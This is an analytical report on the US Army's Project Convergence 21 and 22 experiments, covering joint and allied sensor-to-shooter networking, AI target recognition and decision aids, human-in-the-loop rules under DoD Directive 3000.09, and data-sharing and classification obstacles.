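# US Army Project Convergence 21 and 22: joint and allied experiments with AI

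## What were Project Convergence 21 and 22, and how were they run?

Project Convergence is a series of field experiments that the US Army began in 2020. Its aim is to link sensors, software and weapons that different organisations developed separately, so that a force can find a target and fire on it sooner. The Army ran the first experiment (PC20) almost alone. In autumn 2021 it brought in the Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force for PC21, and in autumn 2022 British and Australian troops joined them for PC22. Nearly everything public about the series comes from the people who ran it or reporters they invited to watch.

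### JADC2 and the sensor-to-shooter chain

The experiments are the Army's part of a larger Pentagon plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2 (CJADC2 since 2023, when the Pentagon added "Combined" to include allies). The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes JADC2 as a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services in a single network, which could in theory allow a faster response to an opponent of similar strength. The Air Force is contributing the Advanced Battle Management System, and the Navy is contributing Project Overmatch. C4ISRNET, a trade publication that reported from PC21, noted that the services had developed their contributions largely separately.

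The network has to speed up the sensor-to-shooter chain, which consists of the steps from detecting a target to firing at it and the links that carry data between them. A drone or radar detects something, and a person or program works out what and where it is. A headquarters then decides whether to attack and with which weapon, and sends the order to a gun, ship or aircraft. The chain usually follows one fixed path. Col. Andre Abadie, one of the planners, told C4ISRNET that JADC2 would replace it with a "kill web", in which any sensor can connect to the most suitable weapon, whichever service owns it.

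Army Futures Command runs the experiments. The Army created it in 2018 to put one four-star general in charge of modernisation, from setting the requirements for a new weapon to retiring it. Lt. Gen. James Richardson, then the command's acting head, described the project's origin in CSIS's *Project Convergence*, a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Army's chief of staff had reminded him of a battalion in Afghanistan that was sent to work for another division and could not exchange data with it. The chief wanted to avoid the same problem with the new weapons. Ed Mornston, the command's intelligence chief, admitted in Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence 2021 Kicks Off; Showcases 110 New Technologies* (2021) that some of the Army's most important new systems did not work with each other.

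### The 2020 trial run

PC20 took place in August and September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground, a test range in the Arizona desert, with about 500 people and 30 technologies. Its main task was to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it. In one run, satellites and drones found targets and sent the data to a base in Washington State, which processed it and sent the result to a weapon at Yuma. The Army managed six meaningful pairings of a sensor with a weapon, and said the process now took seconds instead of many minutes. The only contribution from another service was a Marine Corps F-35B fighter borrowed from a nearby base. In *Project Convergence*, an article for a military journal, Richardson (2022) called PC20 "rudimentary and ground-centric". Many of the technologies could not pass data to one another, so within a year the command set up a laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground,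 Maryland, to find such faults before the desert experiments.

### PC21: seven problems and five questions

The main live-fire events of PC21 ran from 12 October to 10 November 2021, after 22 smaller events earlier in the year. Most took place at Yuma and at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, but the scenarios used more than half a dozen sites across the United States to imitate the distances of the Pacific. The main participants were the Army's 82nd Airborne Division and a multi-domain task force. The division sent its commander, its staff and parts of its units down to company level. The task force is a new kind of formation that the Army wants to fight from scattered positions, such as Pacific islands. According to the Congressional Research Service, the other services' equipment included a Marine Corps radar, the Navy's SM-6 missile, and an Air Force F-35 and B-1 bomber.

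Breaking Defense reported 110 technologies, about 35 of them from the other services. The Congressional Research Service gives 107, and Richardson's article gives "180-plus" without explaining the difference. C4ISRNET's figures of 15 types of sensor and 19 types of weapon, in 27 different combinations, are a better measure of the growth since 2020.

A joint board of directors governed the experiment. The Army formed it in December 2020, and it came to have 19 three-star officers (lieutenant generals and vice admirals) from all five services, including the Joint Staff officers responsible for future concepts and for JADC2. It met every month. The Army carried much of the overhead, and each service paid for what it brought. Richardson told the CSIS audience that the members needed about six months just to agree on what they wanted to find out. They settled on five questions:

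1. Which emerging technologies contribute to fighting across all domains?
2. Which of them help a force break through "anti-access and area-denial" defences, the layers of missiles, air defences and artillery that keep an opponent out of a region or pin it down there?
3. How do AI, autonomy, robotics and common data standards speed up decisions and manoeuvre?
4. How much bandwidth does a joint network need?
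5. How do the technologies perform when connections are poor or keep dropping out?

These are questions for exploration. None of them, in this public form, sets a mark that a technology could miss.

The board then agreed on seven scenarios, which the Army called "use cases". The first three below needed all the services. The other four centred on ground forces and included most of the autonomous systems.

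1. The services build a shared picture of friendly and enemy forces, with help from sensors in low Earth orbit.
2. They defend together against an enemy missile attack.
3. They strike targets with one another's weapons as a crisis turns into open conflict.
4. A partly autonomous system resupplies troops.
5. Robots and AI software carry out a reconnaissance mission.
6. Soldiers wearing a head-mounted display, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, make an air assault.
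7. Troops in vehicles attack with the help of AI.

The services nominated technologies for each scenario months in advance. Engineers at Army Futures Command mapped how these would connect and tested the connections at Aberdeen.

### How the Army collected its data, and what it did on Fridays

Gary Lambert, of the command's Research and Analysis Center, led the data collection. He said at CSIS that the team broke the five questions down into things it could measure, then decided who would collect each one, where, when and how. Some data came from system logs, and some from observers who watched soldiers use the equipment. The analysts divided their work into the individual technologies, the scenario as a military operation, the network, and how well the services' systems fitted together. They reported during the runs so that the organisers could make changes, and stored everything in a repository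 for comparison with later years. Lambert contrasted this with the Network Integration Evaluations, an earlier Army series that he likened to a "petting zoo" because companies brought their products to the field with almost no laboratory work beforehand.

PC21 had a proper plan but no outside assessors. Four agencies formed the core of the data team, and three of them belonged to Army Futures Command. The fourth, the Army Test and Evaluation Command, had its commander on the board. Lambert's centre reported directly to Richardson, who was also the exercise director, according to Thompson (2021), *Army’s Project Convergence puts ultramodern warfare tools to the test*. Lambert argued that this arrangement kept the analysts independent of the offices that promote particular ideas or weapons. That may well be right, but the command itself still had an interest in seeing its flagship event succeed.

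Each scenario ran for about a week, although the first needed two more weeks because the services could not get their pictures of the battlefield to match. Col. Tobin Magsig, who planned the exercise, said that on Fridays the organisers denied GPS, satellite communications and line-of-sight radio to see whether the systems adapted, for example by switching to a satellite in a different orbit. Richardson added, half joking, that on some Mondays the network was already degraded and "we did it to ourselves". The Friday test was easier than one an enemy would set, because the jamming lasted a day and followed four days spent making the links work. Shortly before PC21 began, the Congressional Research Service had asked in *The Army's Project Convergence* (2021) how the Army would function if it lost a large part of the radio spectrum, say after an attack on US satellites. Richardson presented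 the Friday sessions as a first step and left the harder version to PC22.

### PC22: two theatres and larger numbers

PC21 had shown the connections working "in ones and twos", as Magsig put it in Army Times' *Project Convergence 2022 will focus on both Indo-Pacific and European scenarios* (2022). The next step was to find out how much they could handle. A real opponent might fire hundreds of missiles in the first two days, and at a million dollars per live shot, nobody can afford to rehearse that. The Army therefore planned to feed data from the live events of 2021 into simulations and raise the load until the network, the radars or the stock of missiles reached its limit. It also planned to involve larger headquarters. One- and two-star commands had directed the units in PC21, while PC22 was to use two corps headquarters, with elements of the Navy's Third Fleet and of a Marine Expeditionary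 Force.

A combined board with British, Australian and Canadian members succeeded the earlier board and oversaw a different set of aims. Defense News' *Project Convergence exercise has new gateway to test emerging tech* (2022) lists six aims. The forces were to set up a shared air and missile defence network, fire into enemy-held territory, and gain a position of advantage. They were also to test the Mission Partner Environment, a network for allies, keep dispersed troops supplied under attack, and identify the rules and authorities that stop the services from operating together.

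PC22 ran from September to November 2022, with the main experiments in October and November. Before that, a three-week communications exercise had linked laboratories and units in the United States, Britain and Australia. The Pacific scenario came first, centred on Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base on the Californian coast, with links to San Clemente Island, Washington State and Hawaii. According to *Project Convergence 2022*, a report for the Army's news service (Lacdan, 2022), about 3,000 people took part in this phase, and its experiments with offensive fires relied on video, simulation and expert input. About 4,000 took part in the European phase at Fort Irwin, the Army's desert training centre in California, where soldiers manoeuvred on the ground in a mix of live and simulated demonstrations. The plan was to break through air defences like those Russia was using in Ukraine and then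 sustain a land campaign. This phase also used the Navy's electronic warfare range at China Lake. Some people may have been counted in both totals, so adding them could overstate the number of participants.

Defense One's *The Military’s Network Warfare Experiment Scaled Up This Year* (2022) describes three scenarios. The third may be the "Technology Gateway" at Yuma, where companies tried roughly 50 products on a separate network. The Army added it because in 2021 many firms had brought new equipment too late. For PC22 as a whole, the Army announced about 300 technologies, while Brig. Gen. Guy Jones, one of its leaders, told Defense News "more than 200".

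Allied analysts now helped with the measurement. According to the UK government's *UK scientists support British Army in US experiment in California*, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory spent several months planning the tests and observations with Lambert's centre, and was part of a joint analysis cell that reported daily.

### What the allies sent

The 20th Armoured Brigade Combat Team led Britain's contribution at Fort Irwin. The 2nd Battalion of the Yorkshire Regiment also took part, including a platoon equipped with robotic vehicles, as did soldiers of the new Ranger Regiment, who worked alongside the US 75th Ranger Regiment. The British force brought 17 technologies, among them the Watchkeeper drone, the Giraffe air surveillance radar and an AI decision aid called Zodiac. A British Army news release carried by Joint Forces (2022) on 8 October, while the experiment was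 under way, lists the "firsts" that Britain hoped to achieve, such as connecting the Giraffe radar to an American network. The UK government's *British Army deploys alongside US and Australian partners for future warfare experiment*, dated 10 November, reports most of the same items as accomplished, in nearly the same words, but it includes no trial data and so is evidence that the events took place more than of how well they went.

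Australia contributed division and brigade command posts, satellite communications and networking equipment. Australian signallers worked at Camp Pendleton, and a medical unit worked at Fort Irwin. Breaking Defense's *How Project Convergence is informing British, Australian military modernization* (2022) also lists a long-range surveillance drone, a swarm of smaller drones, and a system that sets up decoy radio networks. In one mission, American sensors supplied targeting information, people in Australia reviewed it, and a live firing followed.

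Canada and New Zealand sent only observers, Lacdan reports. In March 2022, Magsig had said that Canada would only observe but had called New Zealand's participation "very likely." In June, the Congressional Research Service still listed both among the allies that the Army planned to include. Canada had more influence than its observer status suggests, since it had joined the governing board in January 2022, but its forces first took a full part in 2024.

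### How many people took part

| | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| PC21, participants | about 1,500 (Richardson) | about 7,000 (Congressional Research Service) |
| PC21, data collectors | about 300 (C4ISRNET) | 900 (Congressional Research Service) |
| PC22, British troops | 450 (UK government) | about 500 (Lacdan) |
| PC22, Australian troops | 110 (Breaking Defense) | about 200 (Lacdan) |

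The large figures for PC21 appear to be plans that were later reported as fact. The Congressional Research Service published both in September 2021, before PC21 began, as what the Army intended, and its June 2022 edition repeated them in the past tense. The Army's own count at the close was roughly 1,500, and its civilian and military heads gave Congress nearly the same number six months later. For data collectors, the lower figure is probably right, because Lambert, who ran the team, also said there were just over 300.

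The total number of participants is less certain. AFCEA's *Project Convergence Conquers Tech Valley of Death*, a report from the opening days, puts it at "more than 5,000 people". Perhaps the 1,500 figure covers only people at the main ranges, and the larger figures add contractors, laboratory staff and distant headquarters. No source explains what its figure includes.

The British figures of "over 450", from Breaking Defense, and 500 probably refer to the same contingent, with the second rounded up. The gap between the Australian figures is too wide for rounding to explain. The lower figure refers to soldiers and comes from a report on Fort Irwin, while the higher one refers to members of the Australian Defence Force across all of PC22, so it may include sailors, air force personnel or the signallers at Camp Pendleton.

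## What did AI and autonomous systems do, and who decided to fire?

In nearly every engagement that the Army and its allies described, software found and classified targets, suggested weapons and relayed messages, and a person decided whether to fire. The one possible exception involved an American jet and a British rocket launcher, but the British statement about it is too vague to show whether a person made the decision. No public account follows a single shot from start to finish, but officers separately described enough of the steps to reconstruct the sequence.

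### Finding and classifying the target

The PC21 reconnaissance scenario shows most fully how a chain began. The Army gave a ground force an area to search and the types of target to look for, and the force sent robots instead of soldiers. By Richardson's account at CSIS, no soldier steered them. They left the roads, avoided obstacles and shared their sensor data. Onboard software identified possible targets, worked out which weapon could best hit each one, and sent the result back.

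An Army article from the test range, *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground supports NGCV testing at Project Convergence 21* (Schauer, 2021), uses the more modest word "semi-autonomous". (NGCV stands for Next Generation Combat Vehicle.) It includes a photograph of a soldier guiding one of the vehicles with a handheld controller during practice. The two accounts may describe different vehicles, or a rehearsal and a later run. Neither reports how often a person had to take over, which would be the best measure of how autonomous the robots were.

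The robots relied on automatic target recognition, software that classifies objects in sensor data as possible targets. The software learns from examples, so a change in terrain or light can cause errors. Lambert said each environment affected the algorithms, and at PC21 they sometimes misclassified targets. Soldiers the Army had trained to program then looked for the cause and changed the code on site during the runs.

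Lambert gave no error rate and did not say whether the software mostly missed real targets or mostly raised false alarms, which can waste a missile or kill the wrong people. Soldiers also kept changing the code, so the runs did not all test the same program. That is a sensible way to find faults, but good results at the end would show only that the software had been fitted to one stretch of Arizona. Lambert concluded that the services needed a huge library of data before such algorithms could work worldwide.

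In the other scenarios, satellites and aircraft did much of the detecting. The analysts recorded how track quality (how accurate and current a target's reported position is) fell when a satellite lost its lock. Lambert thought PC21 had depended too heavily on satellites and aircraft and wanted more ground sensors.

### Choosing a weapon

The Army's main program for pairing reported targets with weapons that could attack them was FIRESTORM, short for "Fires Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations". It is a decision aid, software that ranks or recommends options for a person to choose from. At PC22 the Army also used a second targeting program, SHOT.

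Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Convergence* (2022) reports that FIRESTORM could not fully communicate with A-10s at PC22. These Air Force planes, which are built to support ground troops, were attacking targets overhead while soldiers on the ground watched the FIRESTORM display. For some of the targets that the tanks had spotted, the program did not count the A-10s as valid weapons. A commander who knew the planes were there could ignore its recommendation, but one with only a few seconds to read a ranked list might never think of them.

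Britain's ZODIAC is also a decision aid, but much less information about it is public. The UK government says that at PC22 it took data from American sensors and fed a multinational intelligence network. This suggests it is more a tool for interpreting intelligence than for assigning weapons. The government did not publish any of ZODIAC's recommendations or say whether commanders followed them.

### Approval and a clear sky

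A person then had to approve the strike. Magsig said that commanders relied on live video for this in the last war, but that in the next one they would have to make do with small amounts of data that still gave them enough confidence to act. A commander who can see less has to rely more on the software's label for the target, which was sometimes wrong.

Even after a strike is approved, friendly aircraft may be in the way. So many drones were flying over Fort Irwin at PC22 that this became one of the main problems of the European phase, and it also came up in the Pacific phase. An Air Force officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that software could send a request for fire from machine to machine, but the sender got no confirmation that the other side had received it or when it would act. The sender therefore could not know whether anyone would clear the airspace. The services worked around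 this by having people type messages to each other over secure chat during the otherwise automated process.

Gen. James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, called the joint force's methods of managing airspace an "industrial age approach". An Army study of the 2017 battle for western Mosul had already found that American and allied forces struggled to keep air strikes, artillery and rockets out of each other's way. Drones have made this problem worse, and the troops at Fort Irwin learned that poor control of the airspace could disrupt even a GPS-guided supply drop.

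### Why an algorithm might shoot a wreck

After a shot, everyone on the network needs to know whether the target is still a threat. Magsig said the services had no fixed message format for one system to report battle damage, such as a destroyed target, to the others.

A wrecked tank can still look like a tank. If a second drone flies over it, recognition software may report a new target, and a program like FIRESTORM may then match another weapon to it. This can happen without either program malfunctioning, because the information that the tank has already been destroyed is in a different service's system. Magsig warned that an algorithm could in this way become "your own enemy" by using up the stock of missiles, but he did not claim that this had happened at PC21. A human approver might catch the mistake, but only if they had heard about the first strike. The services' teams in the desert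 drafted a standard damage message and proposed it to the Joint Staff.

### Trucks, swarms and a robotic platoon

Many of the autonomous machines had no part in firing. At Yuma in 2021, large trucks with trailers drove along the range roads with nobody aboard. Safety planners had to consider where to put them so that they would do the least damage if something went wrong. Schauer reported in late October that the scenarios had so far caused no injuries. Magsig said Amazon was probably ahead of the Army in autonomous delivery.

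At PC22 the Army combined unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles with software called the Sustainment Planning Tool, which planned the deliveries. *Project Convergence 22* (Gully, 2022), an article from the Army's logistics command, reports that the tool produced optimised plans 120 to 160 times faster than staff did. At that rate, a plan that takes people eight hours would take three or four minutes. The article does not report whether anyone compared the quality of the plans or counted the time staff would need to check them.

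The allies' machines were closer to the fighting. Australia's swarm of small drones used AI software to send target data to FIRESTORM, an American decision aid. Breaking Defense, drawing on a handout for reporters and a British press release, reported that Britain's robotic platoon carried out surveillance and targeting missions. The British government said only that the platoon was "digitally integrated" with the allies for the first time. Neither source reports that the platoon's vehicles fired.

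### How much faster did the chain become?

The Army and its allies made several claims about speed, and they did not all time the same thing.

| Claim | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| PC20: from 20 minutes to 20 seconds (C4ISRNET) | Detection of a threat | Launch of a response |
| PC21: from 14 minutes to "seconds" (Richardson at CSIS) | A soldier sees the enemy | Rounds hit the target |
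| PC22: from "minutes to seconds" (UK government) | Not stated | Not stated |

The 14-minute figure is an average from the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, where a soldier watches a mock enemy come down a valley and calls for fire. The 20-minute figure has no published source. Neither comparison is between the same troops doing the same task with and without the new software, so neither can show how much of the gain came from AI. Some of it must have come from the months of laboratory preparation.

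At long range, Richardson's "seconds" probably covers the data and the decision but not the shell's flight, since an artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute. The 2021 result does not show a further improvement on the 2020 one. C4ISRNET reported that the Army put less effort into cutting the time in PC21 and more into connecting a wider range of equipment.

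The most useful criticism came from Lambert himself, who said the team had been optimising the lower part of the chain, from the satellite down to the weapon, and had somewhat forgotten how hard it is to get a satellite into the right place and how long it may take to come round again. The wait for a sensor therefore fell outside the fast part of the chain, and PC22 suggests that clearing the airspace did too. The claim that software can pass a target to a weapon within seconds is believable, but a commander who wants to know how soon a missile will arrive must include these delays too.

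At PC21 the Army tried 27 combinations of sensors and weapons, about 9 per cent of the 285 possible pairings between its 15 types of sensor and 19 types of weapon. Many of those pairings would be pointless, such as a missile-warning satellite directing a short-range gun, so the Army surely tried a larger share of the useful ones. But it did not publish how often each combination worked, or whether one that used two sensors counted once or twice. The figure of 27 is therefore weak evidence that any sensor could direct any weapon.

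### The F-35 and the British launcher

Britain and Australia seem to have given opposite accounts of the human role at PC22. The UK government announced that an American F-35 had "cued fires" for a British GMLRS rocket launcher "without the requirement for a person in the loop". Brig. Gen. Warren Gould of the Australian Army told reporters that the American sensor data that led to a live firing in Australia travelled electronically "with humans in the loop".

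A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. The British sentence does not specify which action no longer needed a person, and "cued" could describe several events. The jet may have sent coordinates straight to the launcher's computer, so that nobody had to read them out or type them in, leaving the crew to decide whether to fire. The launcher may also have aimed itself and waited for the crew, or it may have fired without anyone's approval.

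The last of these is the least likely. An F-35 has a pilot, who may well have chosen the target. A British launcher that fired on its own would also have been major news, yet the government listed this item between an intelligence tool and 3D-printed spare parts. The release does not make clear whether the launcher fired a rocket at all. If the crew did decide whether to fire, the British and Australian accounts are compatible, because Britain had stopped using people to relay the data and Australia was stressing that people still checked it. To settle the matter, Britain would have to say who selected the target and who, if anyone, could have stopped the launch.

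### Did policy require a human decision?

Magsig told the CSIS audience that there "still has to be a human on the loop", and then that Pentagon policy required a human decision-maker for lethal weapons. These are different rules, and neither appears in that form in the policy, Directive 3000.09. The version in force during both experiments was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with administrative changes from 2017. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it does not require a person to approve every shot.

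The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, and the services could use one for lethal force without special permission. Software may find, track and prioritise targets and cue them to the operator, as long as a person selects which to engage. FIRESTORM fits this description if a person actually chooses the targets. The F-35 mission also fits if the pilot or the British launcher crew chose the target, although the American directive does not bind a British crew.

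An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. The 2012 text allowed such weapons, under human supervision, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but never to target people. It also allowed some non-lethal uses, such as jamming equipment. Any other autonomous weapon needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. In urgent cases the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review.

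So Magsig described offensive strikes correctly in practice, but was wrong about the general rule. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, which could mean that no programme had met the conditions or that officials had granted waivers. An Army missile that chose its own targets would have been a major departure. For missile defence, however, the directive let a supervised machine select and shoot at targets during a mass attack, and one of PC21's scenarios rehearsed such an attack.

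If an armed robot lost its communications, as equipment did in the Friday jamming sessions, the directive also barred it from attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Once a weapon had passed its first operational test, the directive required further testing after any change to its software. The soldiers at PC21 could rewrite the recognition code between runs because they were working on prototypes, but doing the same to a fielded weapon in wartime would require further testing.

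The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, two months after PC22, and kept the central sentence about human judgement. DoD ManTech reported that an official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for leaving the old ambiguities in place. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does, however, clarify that a general class of target, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group" that an operator can be said to have selected. The PC21 robots received an instruction naming such a class. They only reported what they found, but an armed robot that fired on the same instruction would count as an autonomous weapon. The new text also excludes tests, exercises and experiments from its definition of fielding, so a prototype could appear at an event like Project Convergence without the review that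 comes before fielding.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the rule within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The paper argues that the whole AI-assisted chain should count as a single weapon system. This would matter for Project Convergence because the sensors, FIRESTORM and launchers might each pass a review that the combination would fail. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the existing definitions need only an update.

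Congress included a section on notification of waivers in the defence act for 2026, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A later Senate bill would put parts of the directive into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. In August 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's official list of directives, still showed the 2023 version. The deadline for replacing it passed in early September, and no new text appears to have been published.

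## Why was it hard for services and allies to share data?

The American services had built their systems separately, so at PC21 one service's computers often could not read another's data, and sometimes misread it. Common standards would fix much of this, but they would not be enough for the allies who joined in 2022, because American secrecy rules can forbid sending data to a British or Australian headquarters even if its computers could read it.

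### The "warmup pitch" that took three weeks

PC21 began with the common operating picture, a single shared display of where friendly and enemy forces are. American forces normally share this picture through the Global Command and Control System-Joint, which links headquarters in a strict hierarchy. The planners assumed that an enemy had disabled that system and tried to connect the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps pictures directly, at the level of two- and three-star commands and below. Magsig told the CSIS audience that the planners had thought of this scenario as a "warmup pitch". It took three weeks instead of the planned one.

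Some of the data that got through arrived with a different meaning. Graphics flipped or turned upside down between services, and a box that was green on the Navy's display turned red on the Army's. Magsig did not say what the box stood for. On standard military maps, green usually marks neutral forces and red marks hostile ones, so such an error could lead the Army to target a neutral force. This kind of error is also harder to catch than a lost message because nothing on the Army's screen would look wrong.

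Gen. John Murray, who led Army Futures Command when PC21 began, said that a commander who wanted the full joint picture would need four screens, because each service had its own tools. "I don't think it's a technology problem," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *At Project Convergence, Army ‘struggling’ to see joint battlefield* (2021). He blamed the services' different procedures and policies for what to display and when. For example, if one service's policy was to remove an enemy vehicle from the map ten minutes after the last sighting, and another's was to leave it there until somebody deleted it, their maps would differ, and faster computers would not fix that.

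Magsig put more weight on the services' lack of some common data standards and of a firmly established data fabric, meaning software that lets separate systems find, translate and exchange each other's data. Lambert also cited firewalls. Murray still seems right about which problem comes first, because a programmer cannot convert one service's symbols into another's until both agree on what the symbols mean. Leaders at Yuma raised the matter with the Joint Staff, which sent a team to the desert. Abadie hoped to repeat the trial once the Joint Staff had produced new message formats.

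After the three weeks, Magsig said, the services were "probably only integrated about 95 percent". He did not say what the figure measured. If he meant the share of symbols that came across correctly, a map with 1,000 symbols would have 50 wrong or missing, and a commander would not know which ones. He may instead have meant the share of systems that the teams connected. The figure sounds more like an impression than a measurement. Lambert more usefully distinguished interoperability from integration, and said the teams had "stitched" the pictures together well enough to run the other scenarios. By that standard the services had a workaround, and true integration would need systems built to common standards from the start.

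### Twenty-eight message formats

A message format is the fixed structure a military system uses to send information, and the receiving system must be able to read it. One format might give a position as latitude and longitude, and another as a map grid reference. Magsig said the joint force had "28 or 24" message formats across existing and future systems.

The simplest way to connect all 28 formats would be to write a two-way translator for every pair, which would take 28 × 27 ÷ 2, or 378 translators. With a common intermediate format, each of the 28 needs only one translator, for a total of 28. If the lower count of 24 formats is right, the totals are 276 and 24. Adding a format to the original 28 would require 28 more translators in the first scheme and one in the second. These figures only illustrate why a common format is attractive. The Army did not say how many translators it used,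 and many of these systems never need to exchange anything.

The common format has its own drawbacks. Every message goes through two translations instead of one, and it can carry only what the format's designers provided for. If the format records positions only to the nearest 100 metres, a receiver cannot recover the sensor's ten-metre accuracy. If the designers left out a type of message, as with the battle damage report, no translator can supply it.

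Richardson accepted that translators would be around for a long time. He said changing every existing system in every service would cost too much, so older ones would keep using translators while new weapons followed one joint standard. Along with different data formats, PC21 used eight waveforms (types of radio signal) and three networks with different levels of secrecy. A target report might therefore need a new format, a different radio and permission to move to another network before it reached a weapon.

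### Two missiles and an island

Translating data takes time, and a moving target changes position in the meantime. Each weapon needs a certain track quality before its crew can fire, and Magsig said that every extra translation or relay made that quality harder to maintain. Missile defence is the most demanding case. In the PC21 scenario, sensors from several services tracked two approaching ballistic missiles. Breaking Defense reported that delays between the sensors left commanders without an accurate location for the threat.

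If a missile is travelling at two kilometres per second and its position takes three seconds to get through the network, the missile will have moved six kilometres by the time the data arrives. Software can project a ballistic path forward, but it needs the exact time of each radar measurement, and the projection is much less reliable for a missile that manoeuvres. Two radars with different delays can also make one missile look like two.

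The services then had to decide who should shoot. Abadie said the Navy knows a missile over water is its job, and the Army may know the same about one over land. He was not sure which service should shoot at a missile heading for an island. He assumed procedures for this existed, but the planners wanted to try it out. If the rule is unclear, both services may fire and waste interceptors, or each may leave the missile to the other. Better data would let both services see the same missile, but it would not determine which should fire, which again supports Murray's view.

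Linking the services is still attractive. McConville pointed out that a Patriot battery, the Army's main air defence system, had depended on Patriot radars, although other radars nearby might detect the same threat. Richardson said that PC21 succeeded in passing data from the Marine Corps' G/ATOR radar to Army command systems. Neither man gave figures for the delay or for the quality of the track on arrival. Two missiles are also a much easier test than the hundreds that a real opponent might fire. Magsig expected these to include cruise and hypersonic missiles arriving at different speeds and from different directions.

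### From a full network to too much data

On some days at PC21, position reports from vehicles, soldiers and other equipment took up 96 per cent of the network's bandwidth. Magsig said the reports came in hundreds of times a second. The remaining 4 per cent had to carry everything else, including the images that a commander might need before approving a strike.

The figure is at least as much evidence of waste as of the Army's need for a much bigger network. Halving the position reports would have raised free capacity from 4 per cent to 52 per cent. A parked truck does not need to report as often as a moving one, and Magsig described some of the traffic as inessential. Lambert expected robots to send the same kind of reports, which would make the problem worse.

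Richardson's answer was to process data "at the edge", close to the sensor. A drone that recognises a tank can send its type, position and time in a short message instead of streaming video to a distant headquarters. But the headquarters then has less evidence to check the software's label against, as it does when approving a strike without video. As a compromise, the drone could send the short message first and a single image when a commander asks for it.

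The Army also overloaded the network to see how much it would take. "We broke the network a couple of times", Richardson said, but he did not say where it broke. One of the board's five questions was how much bandwidth a joint network needs, and the organisers did not give a number at CSIS.

The complaint was different a year later, when Lt. Gen. Clint Hinote of the Air Force said that PC22 had produced too much data and that the forces had not managed to "correlate and fuse it" as they wanted (Breaking Defense, *At Project Convergence, data management is Army's biggest challenge*, 2022). Correlating reports means working out whether, for example, three sightings of a tank are three tanks or one, and fusing them means combining the sightings into a single, better estimate. Until someone does this, each new sensor makes the map more crowded but not necessarily more accurate.

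Hinote saw the glut of data as a sign of progress, since a few years earlier the machines would not have been exchanging data at all. He was partly right, but FIRESTORM's trouble with the A-10s meant that commanders lacked some important data even though they had too much of other data.

Part of the remedy is to send people less data. *Connectivity, data management drive future warfighting advantages* (Thompson, 2022) reports that Lt. Gen. Scott McKean, who directed PC22, said a corps commander and a battalion commander need different information. Christine Wormuth, the Army secretary, wanted commanders trained to understand the data. She also wanted more guidance from the Pentagon on standardising it, which the services had already asked for in 2021.

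### Data that an ally may not see

Allies bring more data formats and equipment, and the Pentagon has little say over which standards they choose. Getting permission to share data is harder still, because American tactical networks carry classified information. Before PC22, US officials called classification a major obstacle to sharing. Wormuth thought Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand were a good place to start because the United States already shared intelligence with them.

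The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains the rules for sharing command data in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). This data is often highly classified because it can show where forces are at that moment and reveal how the United States obtained it. An official can also add a label that restricts which countries may see the data. The label NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes all foreign countries, while other labels allow only named countries.

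These labels are hard to remove, even when officials agree that they are too strict or that sharing would serve American interests. Officials told GAO about a database that is critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia but is marked SECRET/NOFORN, so the two allies cannot use it. GAO did not name the database or connect it with Project Convergence.

The United States cannot remove every barrier by itself, because coalition members also need data-sharing agreements with each other. It may have agreements with both Australia and Japan, for example, but if those two have no agreement with each other, officials cannot put them on the same network.

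### How three countries joined their networks

Work on PC22's allied network began with the three-week communications exercise, run from a hub at the Aberdeen laboratory. *Army prepares joint, coalition network for next Project Convergence* (Heininger, 2022) reports that participants connected more than 50 technologies and tried out software that would give all three countries a common operating picture.

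In California, a team under Col. Curtis Nowak then built the network and fixed its faults, while Britain's 1 Signal Regiment supported the part that served the British brigade. Nowak wanted allies inside the same network architecture so that information could move "at machine speed". The alternative was for people to pass information along by word of mouth, which an American network engineer called the "telephone game" (Heininger, 2022, *Massing all combat power at one time*).

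The network included handheld devices for smaller units, which came from a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme. The devices gave soldiers from different countries voice, data and a shared map. The Army combined military and commercial satellite links to keep data moving as reliably as possible over long distances. It also continued work from PC21 on a data fabric for units in the field.

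Bombardier Nicola Hardy of the British brigade told Thompson that British and American soldiers could then "send missions both ways". American sensor data also reached Australia, where it led to the live firing.

Even when their systems are connected, forces may not act on the data they receive. Army leaders told Heininger that they were also trying to build enough trust for one country to fire based on another's sensor data. That trust depends on track quality. A British gunner who receives American coordinates, for example, needs to know how old they are and how far off they might be.

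Neither Heininger nor Thompson explains how the organisers dealt with the release rules. The organisers may have allowed only data that all three countries could already see, or obtained special permission for the experiment. Either would be sensible for a planned event, but a coalition in a sudden war might not have months to sort its data or arrange exceptions.

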